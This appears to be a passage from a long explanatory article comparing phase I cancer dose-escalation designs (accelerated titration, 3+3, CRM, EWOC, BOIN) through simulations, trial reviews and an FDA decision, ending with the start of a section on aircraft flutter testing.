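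The FDA has sometimes asked for stricter rules. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens et al., 2015) describes a trial plan that the FDA reviewed in 2012. The agency told the investigators to treat at least three patients per level as soon as one patient had a grade 2 side effect that might be due to the drug. They could at most double the dose at each step, and after that first side effect they could raise it by no more than 50%.

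### Raising a patient's own dose

In design 1, a patient who has a DLT drops one level for the next course and everyone else stays where they are. The other three designs add intrapatient escalation, with these rules:

- If the last course caused no side effects or only mild ones, the patient's dose goes up for the next course.
- If it caused a moderate side effect, the dose stays the same.
- If it caused a DLT or worse, the dose goes down one level. Dancey and colleagues note that such patients usually leave the trial instead.

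In designs 3 and 4, patients go up by double steps during the accelerated phase and by single steps afterwards. Reductions are always single steps.

Some trials use a stricter rule that lets a patient move up only after new patients have tried the next dose level. This helps investigators tell an immediate reaction from one that has built up over several courses, though Dancey and colleagues call the rule cumbersome. They want a minimum number of new patients at every level, and want decisions to escalate to be based on what happens to those patients. Patients who have climbed to a dose are a selected group, because the rules hold back anyone who reacted badly to a lower one.

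### The model behind the simulations

Simon and colleagues could not simply replay old trials under new rules, because nobody knows how those patients would have reacted to doses they never received. They fitted a statistical model to the old trials instead, and used it to generate artificial patients. The model gives the severity of a patient's worst side effect in one course as

y = log(d + aD) + b + e

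where

- d is the dose in this course.
- D is the total dose the patient received in all earlier courses.
- a is the strength of cumulative toxicity. If a is zero, earlier doses make no difference.
- b is the patient's own sensitivity to the drug. It varies from patient to patient along a normal (bell-shaped) curve but stays the same for one patient in every course.
- e is the chance variation from one course to the next in the same patient. It also follows a normal curve, with a mean of zero.

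The value of y is observed only as a grade, set by three thresholds, K1, K2 and K3. Side effects are absent or mild below K1, moderate between K1 and K2, dose-limiting between K2 and K3, and unacceptable above K3.

Because the model uses the logarithm of the dose, every 40% step adds the same amount to y, about 0.34. Dividing the distance between two thresholds by this amount gives the number of steps between them.

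For a new patient, D is zero. If the average sensitivity is also zero, as it was in the simulations, the chance of a grade 2 side effect or worse is

Φ((log d − K1) / √(σb² + σe²))

where σb and σe are the standard deviations of b and e, and Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a given value. Replacing K1 with K2 or K3 gives the chance of a DLT or of an unacceptable side effect.

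One of the trials tested chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, an experimental cancer drug. Its K1 was 13.7 steps above the starting dose, and the two kinds of variation together had a standard deviation of about 3.2 steps. Under the formula, the chance of a moderate or worse side effect is practically zero at the starting dose, 4% at eight steps above it, and 54% at 14 steps.

Simon and colleagues fitted the model to 20 trials of nine drugs by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. For each trial, they generated 1,000 sets of simulated data and applied all four designs to them. Every simulated patient stayed in the trial for three courses of treatment.

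The model has two weaknesses that matter for intrapatient escalation. It uses the worst side effect in any organ and ignores which organ was affected. Also, only 9.5% of the patients had their dose raised, even though Simon and colleagues picked the 20 trials because their plans included unusual escalation methods. The simulated effects of raising doses therefore depend heavily on the equation being right.

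### One simulated trial, patient by patient

Simon and colleagues publish one simulated trial in full, using design 4 and the values from the chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide trial. Level 1 is the starting dose, each level is 40% above the last, and a new patient enters each time the others begin another course. The table shows each patient's dose level during the first six periods.

| Period | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Patient 6 |
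|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | | | | |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| 4 | | 7 | 7 | 7 | | |
| 5 | | | 9 | 9 (grade 2) | 9 | |
| 6 | | | | 9 | 11 | 11 (grade 2) |

The first three patients have no more than mild side effects in any course. Patient 4 has a grade 2 side effect in the second course, at level 9, and stays at that level. This does not end the accelerated phase, because it is only the first such event. The safeguard Dancey and colleagues describe would not end it either, since patients 3 and 5 take the same dose in the same period without trouble.

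Patient 6 then has the second grade 2 side effect, at level 11, and the accelerated phase ends. Patients 7 and 8 join at level 11 to complete the cohort. Under design 3, patient 4's side effect would not have counted because it occurred in a second course, so the next new patient would have started at level 13.

The trial then proceeds conventionally. Three new patients start at each of levels 12, 13 and 14, and none has a DLT in the first course. At level 15, patient 19 has a grade 3 side effect, so the cohort grows to six, and patient 22 then has a grade 4 side effect. These two DLTs are enough to stop the escalation. Three more patients start at level 14, which brings that level to six, and none of the six has a DLT in the first course. Level 14 is therefore the recommended dose. The trial takes 26 patients in total.

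Only five patients started below level 11. Conventional cohorts of three would have put 30 people on those ten levels.

"One patient per level" also understates how much investigators learn as they raise the dose. From period 3 to period 5, three patients are on the same dose at the same time, one new and two whose doses have been raised to that level. Design 4 uses data from all three, while design 3 uses data only from the new one. This advantage is smaller in real trials, because many patients leave after one or two courses when their cancer grows.

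The recommended dose, level 14, was a little over a third of the true MTD, which Simon and colleagues define as the highest level at which fewer than 25% of patients have a DLT in their first course. In the model they used to generate the data, the true MTD was level 17, three steps higher, and only about 5% of patients would have a DLT at level 14. The trial stopped early through bad luck, since the true DLT rate at level 15 was 9% and the 3+3 rule stops at a dose like that about one time in twelve.

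Simon and colleagues also fitted their model to the results from the 26 patients. The model estimated a DLT rate of 22% at level 16, so by the same definition the recommended dose would have been within one step of the true MTD. But its estimate that 12% of patients would have grade 4 toxicity at level 16 was about four times the true rate, because there were few grade 4 cases among the 26 patients.

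The fitted model also gives an estimate of how much the right dose differs between people. Level 16 or 17 looked reasonable for the average patient, but level 19 looked better for someone one standard deviation less sensitive, and level 14 or 15 looked better for someone one standard deviation more sensitive. The dose rises more than fivefold from level 14 to level 19, so any single dose will be too high for some patients and too low for others.

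### What the simulations found

The table gives the averages per trial over all 20 sets of values. The side-effect rows count each patient once, by their worst grade in three courses.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| No more than grade 1 | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Grade 3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Grade 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
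| Share with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

Simon and colleagues count the patients in the second row as undertreated. The accelerated designs cut the number of these patients by at least two thirds and estimated the MTD about as accurately as design 1. They could do this with far fewer people because all four designs treat similar numbers of patients near the MTD, and the information about the MTD comes from those patients.

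Design 2 needs about 15 fewer patients per trial than design 1, but it is no faster when patients are plentiful because it goes through the same 40% steps. In the simulations it needed slightly more cohorts than design 1 because it sometimes went past the target and had to come back down. Designs 3 and 4 are faster because their double steps skip every other level during the accelerated phase.

Design 3 has little advantage over design 4. It leaves about one fewer patient undertreated, but about one more has grade 4 toxicity.

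### Eighteen patients spared, two more harmed

Compared with design 1, design 4 leaves about 18 fewer patients undertreated per trial and adds about two with grade 3 or 4 toxicity. In those terms, the tradeoff looks excellent. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* similarly describes fewer patients on low doses without a significant increase in the number who have DLTs.

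For a patient deciding whether to join, the chance of a severe side effect matters more than the number of cases in the trial. That chance rises from 18% under design 1 to 45% under design 4, and the chance of a grade 4 side effect rises from 5% to 15%.

Both descriptions are correct. They differ so much because most of the 18 patients never enter the trial under design 4, rather than entering and getting a better dose. The number of patients per trial with at least a grade 2 side effect barely changes, from 16.6 in design 1 to 16.4 in design 4. But design 4 has very few other patients, so those with side effects make up a much larger share.

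People who no longer spend weeks on a very low dose may benefit if they can join another trial or start another treatment. If this was the only trial open to them, they lose a small chance of benefit but avoid the burden of taking part. The simulations do not include these outcomes.

Intrapatient escalation, which raises a patient's own dose, is the part of the design meant to help those who enrol, but it accounts for much of the extra harm. Simon and colleagues also ran the accelerated designs without it. In design 4, the single-patient levels and double steps alone cut the number of undertreated patients from 23.3 to 7.0 and added 0.8 patients with grade 3 or 4 toxicity. Adding intrapatient escalation cut the number of undertreated patients by another 2.2 but added 1.2 patients with severe toxicity. It therefore spared fewer than two patients from undertreatment for each extra severe case,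 compared with about 20 for the single-patient levels and double steps.

Design 2 without intrapatient escalation is even better on safety. It leaves 13 fewer patients undertreated than design 1, and the number with grade 3 or 4 toxicity stays at 7.4, although slightly more of those cases are grade 4.

That is a good argument for treating intrapatient escalation as optional. The argument for using it is that it is fairer to the earliest patients, who have no other way of reaching a useful dose, and to people who tolerate a drug unusually well, for whom the standard dose may be too low. Simon and colleagues expected it to help most where patients differ a lot from one another but each reacts consistently from course to course, though few of their 20 trials fitted that description.

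Some of the 18 patients may not have been undertreated. If a targeted drug reaches its full effect at a dose with few side effects, raising the dose until patients feel unwell gives them no extra benefit.

### Drugs with steep toxicity curves

Intrapatient escalation needs moderate side effects to appear at doses well below those that cause severe ones. The rules stop a patient's dose from rising after a moderate side effect, but this doesn't protect a patient whose first reaction is severe.

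In the 20 trials, the median distance from moderate toxicity to DLT was about 2.7 steps of 40%. The distance was shorter than a double step in seven trials, and shorter than a single step in four of those. These four included all three trials in which accelerated titration added more than three cases of grade 4 toxicity. The three trials tested pyrazine diazohydroxide, cyclopentenyl cytosine and 9-aminocamptothecin.

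The fitted values can be used to calculate the risk of doubling the dose of one of these drugs at the wrong moment. Suppose investigators have used double steps from the starting dose and reached the last level below the one at which the average patient has a 50% chance of moderate toxicity. The table gives a new patient's chance of grade 4 toxicity at that level, one 40% step above it, and one double step above it. It also includes the chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide trial from the worked example for comparison.

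| Drug | At that level | One 40% step up | One double step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrazine diazohydroxide | under 0.1% | 10% | 72% |
| Cyclopentenyl cytosine | 7% | 33% | 73% |
| 9-aminocamptothecin | 5% | 37% | 82% |
| Chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Investigators testing pyrazine diazohydroxide would have almost no reason to stop before the dangerous step. A new patient at the lower level has about a 13% chance of a moderate or worse side effect, and one moderate side effect is not enough to end the accelerated phase. For the other two drugs, even a 40% step would be uncomfortably large.

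The steepness of the curve can change with the way investigators give the drug, so they cannot always look it up. The distance from moderate to unacceptable toxicity was 3.3 steps in one trial of pyrazine diazohydroxide, 1.8 in another and 1.1 in a third. Patients in the third trial received the drug daily for five days in each course, while those in the other two received single doses.

Any of these designs could easily have missed the dangerously low blood pressure that some patients developed in a real trial of cyclopentenyl cytosine. *Phase I clinical trial of continuous infusion cyclopentenyl cytosine* (1995) reports on 26 adults who received the drug as a 24-hour infusion every three weeks, starting at 1 mg per square metre per hour. At 2.5 mg or less, nobody had the reaction. At 3.5 mg, one of 12 patients did. At 4.7 mg, four of 11 did, and two of them died despite attempts at resuscitation.

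The step from 3.5 to 4.7 mg was only 34%, so conventional increments did not prevent the deaths. Double steps from the starting dose would have gone to about 2, 4 and then 8 mg. The single patient at 4 mg would probably have had normal blood pressure, and the next patient would then have received 8 mg, well over the dose at which two people died. Other side effects might have ended the accelerated phase before then, but the blood pressure problem probably would not have.

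The reaction's timing made it even harder to detect. Of the four patients affected at 4.7 mg, two had the reaction in their first course, one in the third and one in the sixth. Investigators who judged a dose only by first courses would have counted only two of the four cases, and even design 4, simulated over three courses, would have missed the case in the sixth.

No one found out why some patients reacted and others did not. Schimmel, Gelderblom and Guchelaar (2007), in *Cyclopentenyl Cytosine (CPEC)*, note that the drug blocked its target enzyme to a similar degree in both groups. They recommend capping the dose and closely monitoring blood levels in any later trial. The cap seems the safer measure, because nothing measured in the patients' blood explained who was at risk.

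Like the FDA, Dancey and colleagues advise smaller steps for drugs whose severe toxicity rises steeply with dose. They advise larger cohorts instead if the main worry is that patients' reactions will vary widely. They consider accelerated titration most suitable for drugs from a familiar class, with side effects that doctors can monitor and reverse. It also suits drugs whose starting dose is very low only because tests in different animal species gave conflicting results.

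Acceleration is also risky when the starting dose is already close to the MTD. Rogatko and colleagues simulated trials that started at the MTD, defined as the dose at which 33% of patients have a DLT. In three versions of accelerated titration, an average of nearly 50% of patients had a DLT. Because the trials started at the MTD, any escalation in the fast phase took patients above it.

### When toxicity builds up

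Cumulative toxicity makes each increase in a patient's own dose affect the patient more than the new dose alone would. In the model, a patient reacts to d + aD, where d is the current dose, D is the total of all earlier doses, and a is the fraction of that total that still counts. The highest value of a in the 20 trials was 0.56, for pyrazine diazohydroxide given as a single dose in each course. At that value, a patient who takes the same dose d three times reacts to the third as if it were 2.1d.

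If the dose doubles each time instead, the second course is 2d but acts like 2.6d, and the third is 4d but acts like 5.7d. A new patient who starts at 4d in the same period gets the effect of 4d alone. If the first patient has a severe reaction, investigators cannot easily tell whether the dose is too high for everyone or only for people who have already had two courses. And because toxicity takes time to build up, later patients may have started at higher doses before the problem becomes visible.

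In the three trials with substantial cumulative toxicity, the dosing schedule seems to have mattered as well as the drug. Two were trials of pyrazine diazohydroxide, given every three weeks at first, but patients' bone marrow recovered slowly and the investigators eventually lengthened the interval to between four and six weeks. The trial that gave the same drug over five days, with four to six weeks between courses, had almost no cumulative toxicity. The third was a trial of flavone acetic acid given weekly, and none of the other four trials of that drug had substantial cumulative toxicity.

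Dancey and colleagues quote a 1996 workshop's conclusion that cumulative toxicity is too rare to justify forbidding intrapatient escalation. The 20 trials are only weak evidence that it is rare, because so few of their patients had their doses raised and many patients in such trials leave after a course or two. When animal studies point to cumulative toxicity, Simon and colleagues favour keeping the single-patient levels and holding each patient's dose constant.

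## Accelerated designs in real trials, and their rivals

Accelerated titration has saved much less in published trials than it did in the 1997 simulations. *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (Penel, Isambert and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 270 cancer trials published between 1997 and 2008, about a tenth of which used accelerated titration. The accelerated trials tested seven dose levels and treated 46% of their patients below the dose recommended for phase II, compared with five levels and 56% in the 3+3 trials. But they did not enrol fewer patients or finish enrolling sooner, and the treatment was no more effective.

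Ten percentage points is four people in a trial of 40. In the simulations, accelerated titration reduced the number of undertreated patients by about 18 per trial. Simon and colleagues counted patients with no more than mild side effects, but the difference in measures is probably too small to explain a gap this large.

The lack of extra benefit is weaker evidence against the design. Suppose that 8% of patients respond at the recommended dose and nobody responds below it. Cutting the share of patients treated below that dose from 56% to 46% would then raise the overall response rate from 3.5% to 4.3%. Researchers would need about 9,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than these trials included.

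### Longer climbs with the same number of patients

Le Tourneau and colleagues compared designs in their 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs, all of which reached a maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The table covers the three designs used in more than one trial. The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses a statistical model to choose each dose.

| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
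|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Median number of dose levels | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean ratio of MTD to starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Mean number of patients | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Mean number below the MTD | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Mean number above the MTD | 9 | 10 | 4 |

Accelerated titration seems to have spared only one patient per trial from a dose below the MTD, but those trials started much further below it. If the MTD is nine times the starting dose, a trial with 40% steps has seven levels below the MTD. With three patients per level, that makes 21 people, close to the 20 in the table. If the MTD is 22 times the starting dose, there are ten levels and 30 people, but the accelerated trials treated only 19 people below the MTD. That suggests they spared about ten patients per trial. The true number is probably lower, because the average is raised by a few trials in which the MTD was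 as much as 216 times the starting dose.

Investigators also chose their own designs, and Le Tourneau and colleagues suspect they preferred faster ones when animal studies suggested a wide gap between useful and toxic doses. The table therefore can't show how many fewer patients any one trial would have needed if it had switched designs. It is even weaker evidence about time, since only 20 of the 84 trials reported how long they took. The median was 26 months for eight 3+3 trials and 28 months for ten accelerated ones.

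### Why the saving shrank

Most real trials spent little time in the accelerated phase. Dancey and colleagues reviewed 36 trials with 911 patients and found that the median trial tested six dose levels in 22 patients. The accelerated phase covered only three of those levels and five of those patients.

Some investigators had made the rules more cautious, ending the fast phase at the first side effect of any kind or at a dose fixed in advance. Many then used steps of 15–30% instead of 40%. Sixteen of the 36 trials did not raise individual patients' doses, although in the simulations raising them contributed little to the saving.

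Dancey and colleagues also say that investigators often started accelerated trials at a much lower dose than they would have used in a conventional trial. Starting at a quarter of the usual dose adds two doublings, which means two more patients and about six more weeks if each level takes one patient and three weeks. With 40% steps and three patients per level, the same lower start would add about 12 patients and 12 weeks. So accelerated titration may have let investigators start lower while adding fewer patients and less time, a benefit that a simple count of patients does not show.

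After escalation, investigators commonly add an expansion cohort, a further group of patients at the chosen dose, to learn more about side effects and benefit. These patients add to total enrolment, and faster escalation does not reduce their number. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, report expansion cohorts of between four and several hundred patients.

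### Pharmacokinetic guidance

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how a drug moves through the body. In the 1980s, Jerry Collins and co-workers at the US National Cancer Institute proposed using it to set the pace of escalation. Collins later helped to develop accelerated titration as well. Their method measures exposure, the concentration of the drug in the blood added up over time, and works like this:

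- Measure exposure in mice at the LD10, the dose that kills 10% of them. This is the target.
- Give the first patients the usual low starting dose and measure their exposure.
- Divide the target by the patients' exposure to estimate how far there is to go.
- Take large steps while exposure is far below the target, then change to conventional steps.

If the target exposure is 16 times the first patients' exposure, one version of the method uses the square root of 16 and makes the first dose increase fourfold. The modified Fibonacci series needs three increases to raise the dose at least fourfold. Another version of the method keeps doubling the dose until exposure reaches about 40% of the target.

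Pharmacokinetic guidance gives investigators a reason to raise doses quickly before any side effects appear. But it depends on people and mice reacting similarly to the same exposure, and on the laboratory returning results before the next cohort starts. It can also miss dangers that blood levels do not predict, such as the low blood pressure in some patients on cyclopentenyl cytosine. Only one of the 84 trials in Le Tourneau's review used the method.

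### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 design bases each decision only on the patients at the current dose. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed an alternative in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that investigators need to find only the dose with a chosen rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), not the whole relationship between dose and toxicity. They also argued that patients should be treated at the current best estimate of that dose.

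Before the trial, the investigators set a target rate, usually 20–30%, and guess the chance of a DLT at each dose level. A common model then gives the chance at level i as

pᵢ^exp(a)

where pᵢ is the initial guess and a is a number that the model estimates from the results. If a is zero, the guesses stand. A positive value lowers the estimated risk at every level, and a negative value raises it.

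For example, suppose the guesses for five levels are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and the target is 20%. Level 3 matches the target at first. If several patients then do better than expected and exp(a) rises to 1.5, the estimates become about 1%, 3%, 9%, 21% and 35%. Level 4 is now closest to the target, so the next patient gets level 4. Investigators usually start at the lowest level anyway and do not skip untried levels.

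Paoletti and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial with five dose levels and a target DLT risk of 20%. The first five patients tolerate levels 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the sixth has a DLT at level 4. The model then estimates a 14% risk at level 3, the closest to the target, so the seventh patient gets level 3. After that patient tolerates it, the recommended dose is level 4 again. A 3+3 trial would have treated its first six patients at levels 1 and 2.

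In the simulations that Paoletti and colleagues review, the 3+3 design was about 20% less likely than the CRM to identify the correct MTD, except when the MTD was at one of the two lowest levels. The CRM had a slightly higher risk of overdosing. A DLT early in a CRM trial can also keep the dose low for a long time. The 3+3 design is less affected when doctors mistake a symptom of the cancer for a side effect of the drug.

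No design was very accurate, and most found the correct MTD less than 60% of the time. Paoletti and colleagues attribute this to small trials and the habit of counting only DLTs. In 54 trials collected by a European cancer research organisation, investigators recorded about 25,000 side effects possibly related to treatment, but used only 161 DLTs to set the MTDs.

A later version, the time-to-event CRM, reduces waiting as well. It counts patients who are still under observation, giving each a weight that grows with time, so someone halfway through without a DLT counts as half an observation. Paoletti and colleagues cite an example with 25 patients and four dose levels in which this cuts the trial from 36 months to 13. If patients enrol faster than side effects appear, however, many may already be on a dose when its dangers become clear.

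Interest in designs that handle late side effects has grown slowly. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* found 141 published trials that used such designs, 58 of them with the time-to-event CRM. Another 76 used the "rolling six", a simpler relative of the 3+3 design that lets up to six patients enrol at a dose level without waiting for earlier results.

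### Escalation with overdose control

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) also updates a model after each patient, but it chooses a more cautious dose. It is a Bayesian method, which means that it starts with a probability for each possible value of the MTD and revises those probabilities as results come in. The next patient gets the dose x for which

P(MTD < x, given the results so far) = α

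where α is the accepted chance of an overdose, often 25%.

Suppose the results leave a 25% chance that the MTD is below 400 mg and a 50% chance that it is below 600 mg. Under EWOC, the next patient gets 400 mg. As more results arrive, the range of likely MTDs narrows and the dose moves closer to the best estimate. However, this protection depends on the model's accuracy, and after one or two patients the probabilities depend almost entirely on the initial assumptions.

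### The Bayesian optimal interval design

In the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), statisticians do most of their work before the trial, when they calculate two limits. At each dose, investigators compare the share of patients with a DLT against those limits. They raise the dose if the share is below the lower limit, reduce it if the share is above the upper one, and otherwise treat more patients at the same dose.

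The usual formula for the lower limit is

ln[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

where φ is the target rate and φ₁ is a rate low enough to show that the dose should go up, commonly 60% of the target. A similar formula gives the upper limit, using a rate 40% above the target. With a target of 30%, the limits are 23.6% and 35.8%.

The resulting rules look much like those of the 3+3 design. With three patients, the dose goes up after no DLTs, stays the same after one and goes down after two. But if two of six patients have a DLT, the 3+3 design must stop, while BOIN can treat more patients at the same dose because the observed rate of 33% lies between its limits. Investigators can also return to a higher dose if further results at the lower one are good, and they can choose a different target for a different drug. A separate safety rule closes any dose that is very likely to be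 too toxic.

### Does acceleration overdose patients?

Critics say that accelerated titration gains speed by giving patients too much drug. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016), which compared eleven designs in simulated trials, provides some of the critics' strongest evidence. In these simulations, 20% of patients had a DLT at the true MTD. The table shows the results for five of the designs when risk rose linearly with dose.

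| Design | Patients per trial | Found the correct dose | Chose too high a dose | Patients above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 15 | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| Simple accelerated titration | 9 | 27% | 56% | 49% |
| CRM | up to 21 | 54% | 22% | 16% |
| EWOC | up to 21 | 40% | 51% | 36% |
| BOIN | up to 21 | 40% | 22% | 13% |

The 49% figure exaggerates the harm within the trial because the accelerated trials were so small. It amounts to about 4.2 patients above the MTD per trial, compared with 3.5 under the 3+3 design. Many of these patients were also only one dose level above it, where 34% of patients had a DLT, about the limit that many trials set.

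Choosing the wrong dose is more worrying, because it affects everyone in the next trial. A dose that causes DLTs in 34% of people has a 66% chance of passing when tested on a single patient, but only about a 42% chance with a 3+3 cohort, including its extra three patients if needed. Continuing to treat one patient per level near the MTD is therefore dangerous.

But the simulated design lacked an important safeguard. It treated one patient per level until the first DLT, whereas the designs Simon and colleagues published also return to ordinary cohorts after the second grade 2 side effect. The starting dose was also only two steps below the MTD, which left few safe levels to pass through quickly. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead started five steps below the MTD and used a steeper curve, the median accelerated trial needed nine patients, compared with 21 for the 3+3 design, and the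 accelerated design found the correct dose only slightly less often (63% compared with 68%).

EWOC, which is designed to limit overdoses, did badly on the straight-line curve too. It put a larger share of patients above the MTD than the 3+3 design did. Its performance evidently depends on the shape of the curve and the settings, so a design is not necessarily safe just because it is model-based.

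Evidence from real trials is mixed. Le Tourneau's averages differ little, with ten patients above the MTD under accelerated titration and nine under the 3+3 design. Dancey and colleagues found that during the accelerated phase, only four of their 36 trials went above the recommended dose and only one patient died from toxicity.

Over the full course of those trials, however, 13 of the 911 patients (1.4%) died from toxicity, almost three times the 0.49% rate that Horstmann and colleagues found in their review of phase I trials. The comparison is rough, because the drugs differed and Dancey's count included suspected cases. Still, acceleration may have contributed to more than the single early death. Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that a large step in the fast phase can also lead to a greater overshoot after the trial has slowed down.

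### The FDA's refusal of EWOC

In June 2012, the FDA reviewed a plan by Rogatko and colleagues to use EWOC in a 30-patient trial of OVI-117, a new cancer drug. The model could have set any dose from 130 to 3,500 mg per square metre of body surface. The FDA refused and required accelerated titration with the stricter rules described earlier, including a ban on more than doubling the dose. It also wanted the plan to state the amount of drug at each level. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had a DLT, the investigators could not go higher, even if the model's calculations supported it.

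Rogatko, who had helped invent EWOC, and his colleagues objected that the FDA had previously accepted trials with the same features. They then compared EWOC with accelerated titration in a large simulation. More patients received doses within 15% of the true MTD under EWOC, and its estimates of the MTD were more accurate when the MTD was far above the starting dose.

On average, 22.8% of patients in the accelerated trials had a DLT, well below the 33% that EWOC aimed for, so these results do not support the charge that accelerated titration routinely overdoses people. The accelerated trials were dangerous only when they started at the MTD, and otherwise their main fault was too much caution.

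The simulations assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of patients, depending on the scenario, would have a moderate or worse side effect at the lowest dose, which helps explain that caution. The first such side effect ended the accelerated phase, so in most scenarios that phase would have lasted only a few patients, and the trial would then have escalated slowly in cohorts of three. Accelerated titration is most useful when the first few doses cause almost no side effects.

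EWOC's settings in the same simulations show why a regulator might want to limit step size. Doses were scaled from 0 (the lowest) to 1 (the highest), and the model started with every value in between equally likely to be the MTD. Those probabilities don't change if the first patient tolerates the lowest dose, so with α at 25%, the second patient's dose is a quarter of the way up the range. For OVI-117, that would have meant a jump from 130 to about 970 mg, more than seven times the first patient's dose.

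The actual plan may have used other assumptions or limited the steps differently. But in a third of the simulated scenarios, the true MTD was only a tenth of the way up the range, so the second patient would have received far too high a dose. The FDA's ban on more than doubling the dose prevents such a jump even if the model is wrong. Investigators can keep that limit and still let a model choose among the doses below it.

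The refusal was not a general objection to statistical models. According to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, the FDA considers model-based designs more likely to recommend the correct MTD and to give more patients an appropriate dose. In 2021, the agency formally recognised BOIN as fit for purpose in dose-finding trials.

### A modern accelerated trial

CC-3 is a bispecific antibody that brings T cells into contact with colorectal cancer cells. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* (Jung, Schlenk and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to test it using accelerated titration with several extra precautions. The first patient gets 50 micrograms a week. A safety committee reviews 21 days of results before choosing the next patient's dose, which can be up to twice as high. Each patient stays on the same dose during the accelerated phase.

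The trial switches to the 3+3 design as soon as one of these things happens:

- A patient has a side effect of grade 2 or higher, unless the cancer or another outside cause clearly explains it.
- A patient has a DLT.
- The dose reaches 800 micrograms.
- The safety committee decides to switch.

If every step doubles the dose, the trial reaches 800 micrograms after four patients and 12 weeks. With 40% steps and three patients per level, it would need 27 patients and 27 weeks to reach the same dose. The trial must slow down at the fixed limit of 800 micrograms, even if nobody has reported a problem.

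The greatest danger is cytokine release syndrome, an immune reaction that can be fatal. If the committee wants more than one patient at a dose level, the investigators must wait at least 72 hours between the patients' first doses, a precaution missing from the 2006 TGN1412 trial. Jung and colleagues consider 72 hours long enough to detect the reaction.

After the switch, patients first receive a priming dose, the last dose that caused no significant trouble. They move up to the dose under test in the second week, or in the third if the committee adds an intermediate dose. This lets the investigators see how each patient reacts before the larger infusion. Once they have found the MTD, they plan to add patients until 20 have received it, so the expansion will probably involve more people than the accelerated phase.

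### Why most trials still use the 3+3 design

The 3+3 design is slowly becoming less common. According to a figure cited by Jaki and colleagues, 96.7% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used it. A review covering 2014 to 2019 found 88%, and Li and colleagues found 74% for 2020–22. The share of trials that used statistical models rose from 1.6% in 1991–2006 to about 10% in 2020–22. These reviews selected trials differently, and some count accelerated titration as a form of the 3+3 design, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

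Li and colleagues blame a lack of time, money, statisticians and published examples to copy. They also say many doctors see model-based designs as a black box. Money and staff can't be the whole explanation, though. Drug companies usually have more of both than universities do, but Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs the two used.

Regulators have also made the familiar 3+3 design a safer choice for investigators. After a refusal like the one in 2012, a company may reasonably decide that a better design is not worth a delay. The 3+3 also has practical advantages, since doctors can check every decision themselves and one mistaken DLT does less damage than it can in the CRM. Rogatko and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they attribute its survival to "tradition" and "comfort level" rather than scientific evidence. Paoletti and colleagues, who want to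 replace the design, concede that it has worked reasonably well for chemotherapy with a narrow range between useful and toxic doses.

BOIN removes some of the practical excuses, because investigators can follow its rules from a printed table. But Li and colleagues found that about 48% of escalation trials never reached an MTD, and a better way to locate one is of limited use in those trials. The spread of targeted drugs probably explains much of that figure. Wong (2015) cites a review of more than 450 trials in which investigators identified an MTD for 99% of cytotoxic drugs but only 64% of targeted ones.

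If a drug causes no DLTs, the 3+3 design still puts at least three patients on every planned dose level. An accelerated trial that slows down only for side effects can reach the top dose with one patient per level and very little information about any dose. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's demand under Project Optimus for proper comparisons between doses. Switching to larger cohorts at a fixed dose, as in the CC-3 trial, lets investigators pass quickly through the lowest levels and still treat enough people at the doses they might use.

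## The cost of a flight-test point and ways to need fewer

In accelerated titration, investigators slow down at the first signs of toxicity. Flight testers also watch for early signs of trouble, but they can calculate roughly where the limit should be and correct the estimate after every flight. The number of test points they need depends largely on how far ahead they can trust that estimate.

Flutter makes that trust hard to establish. It is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow, so each swing of the wing or tail can be larger than the last, and the structure can break within seconds. It is mostly a danger to fast aircraft, but *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) mentions home-built aircraft that fluttered at 55 mph.

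In the early years of aviation, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it would flutter. Von Schlippe introduced a more cautious method in Germany in 1935. He shook the aircraft at gradually higher speeds and plotted the size of the response, which rises steeply as flutter approaches. The method worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test.

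### One cycle of flutter clearance

Today's tests still follow Von Schlippe's basic idea. One cycle goes like this:

1. The pilot holds a steady speed and altitude.
2. A device shakes the aircraft, often in a sweep through a range of frequencies. The aim is to excite all the important modes, the structure's natural patterns of bending and twisting.
3. Engineers measure the damping of each mode, which is how quickly its vibration dies away.
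4. They plot damping against speed and extend the trend to the next planned speed.
5. If the expected damping is high enough, the test director clears the pilot to accelerate to that speed.

For a lightly damped mode, the size of the vibration after n cycles is roughly

starting size × e^(−2πζn)

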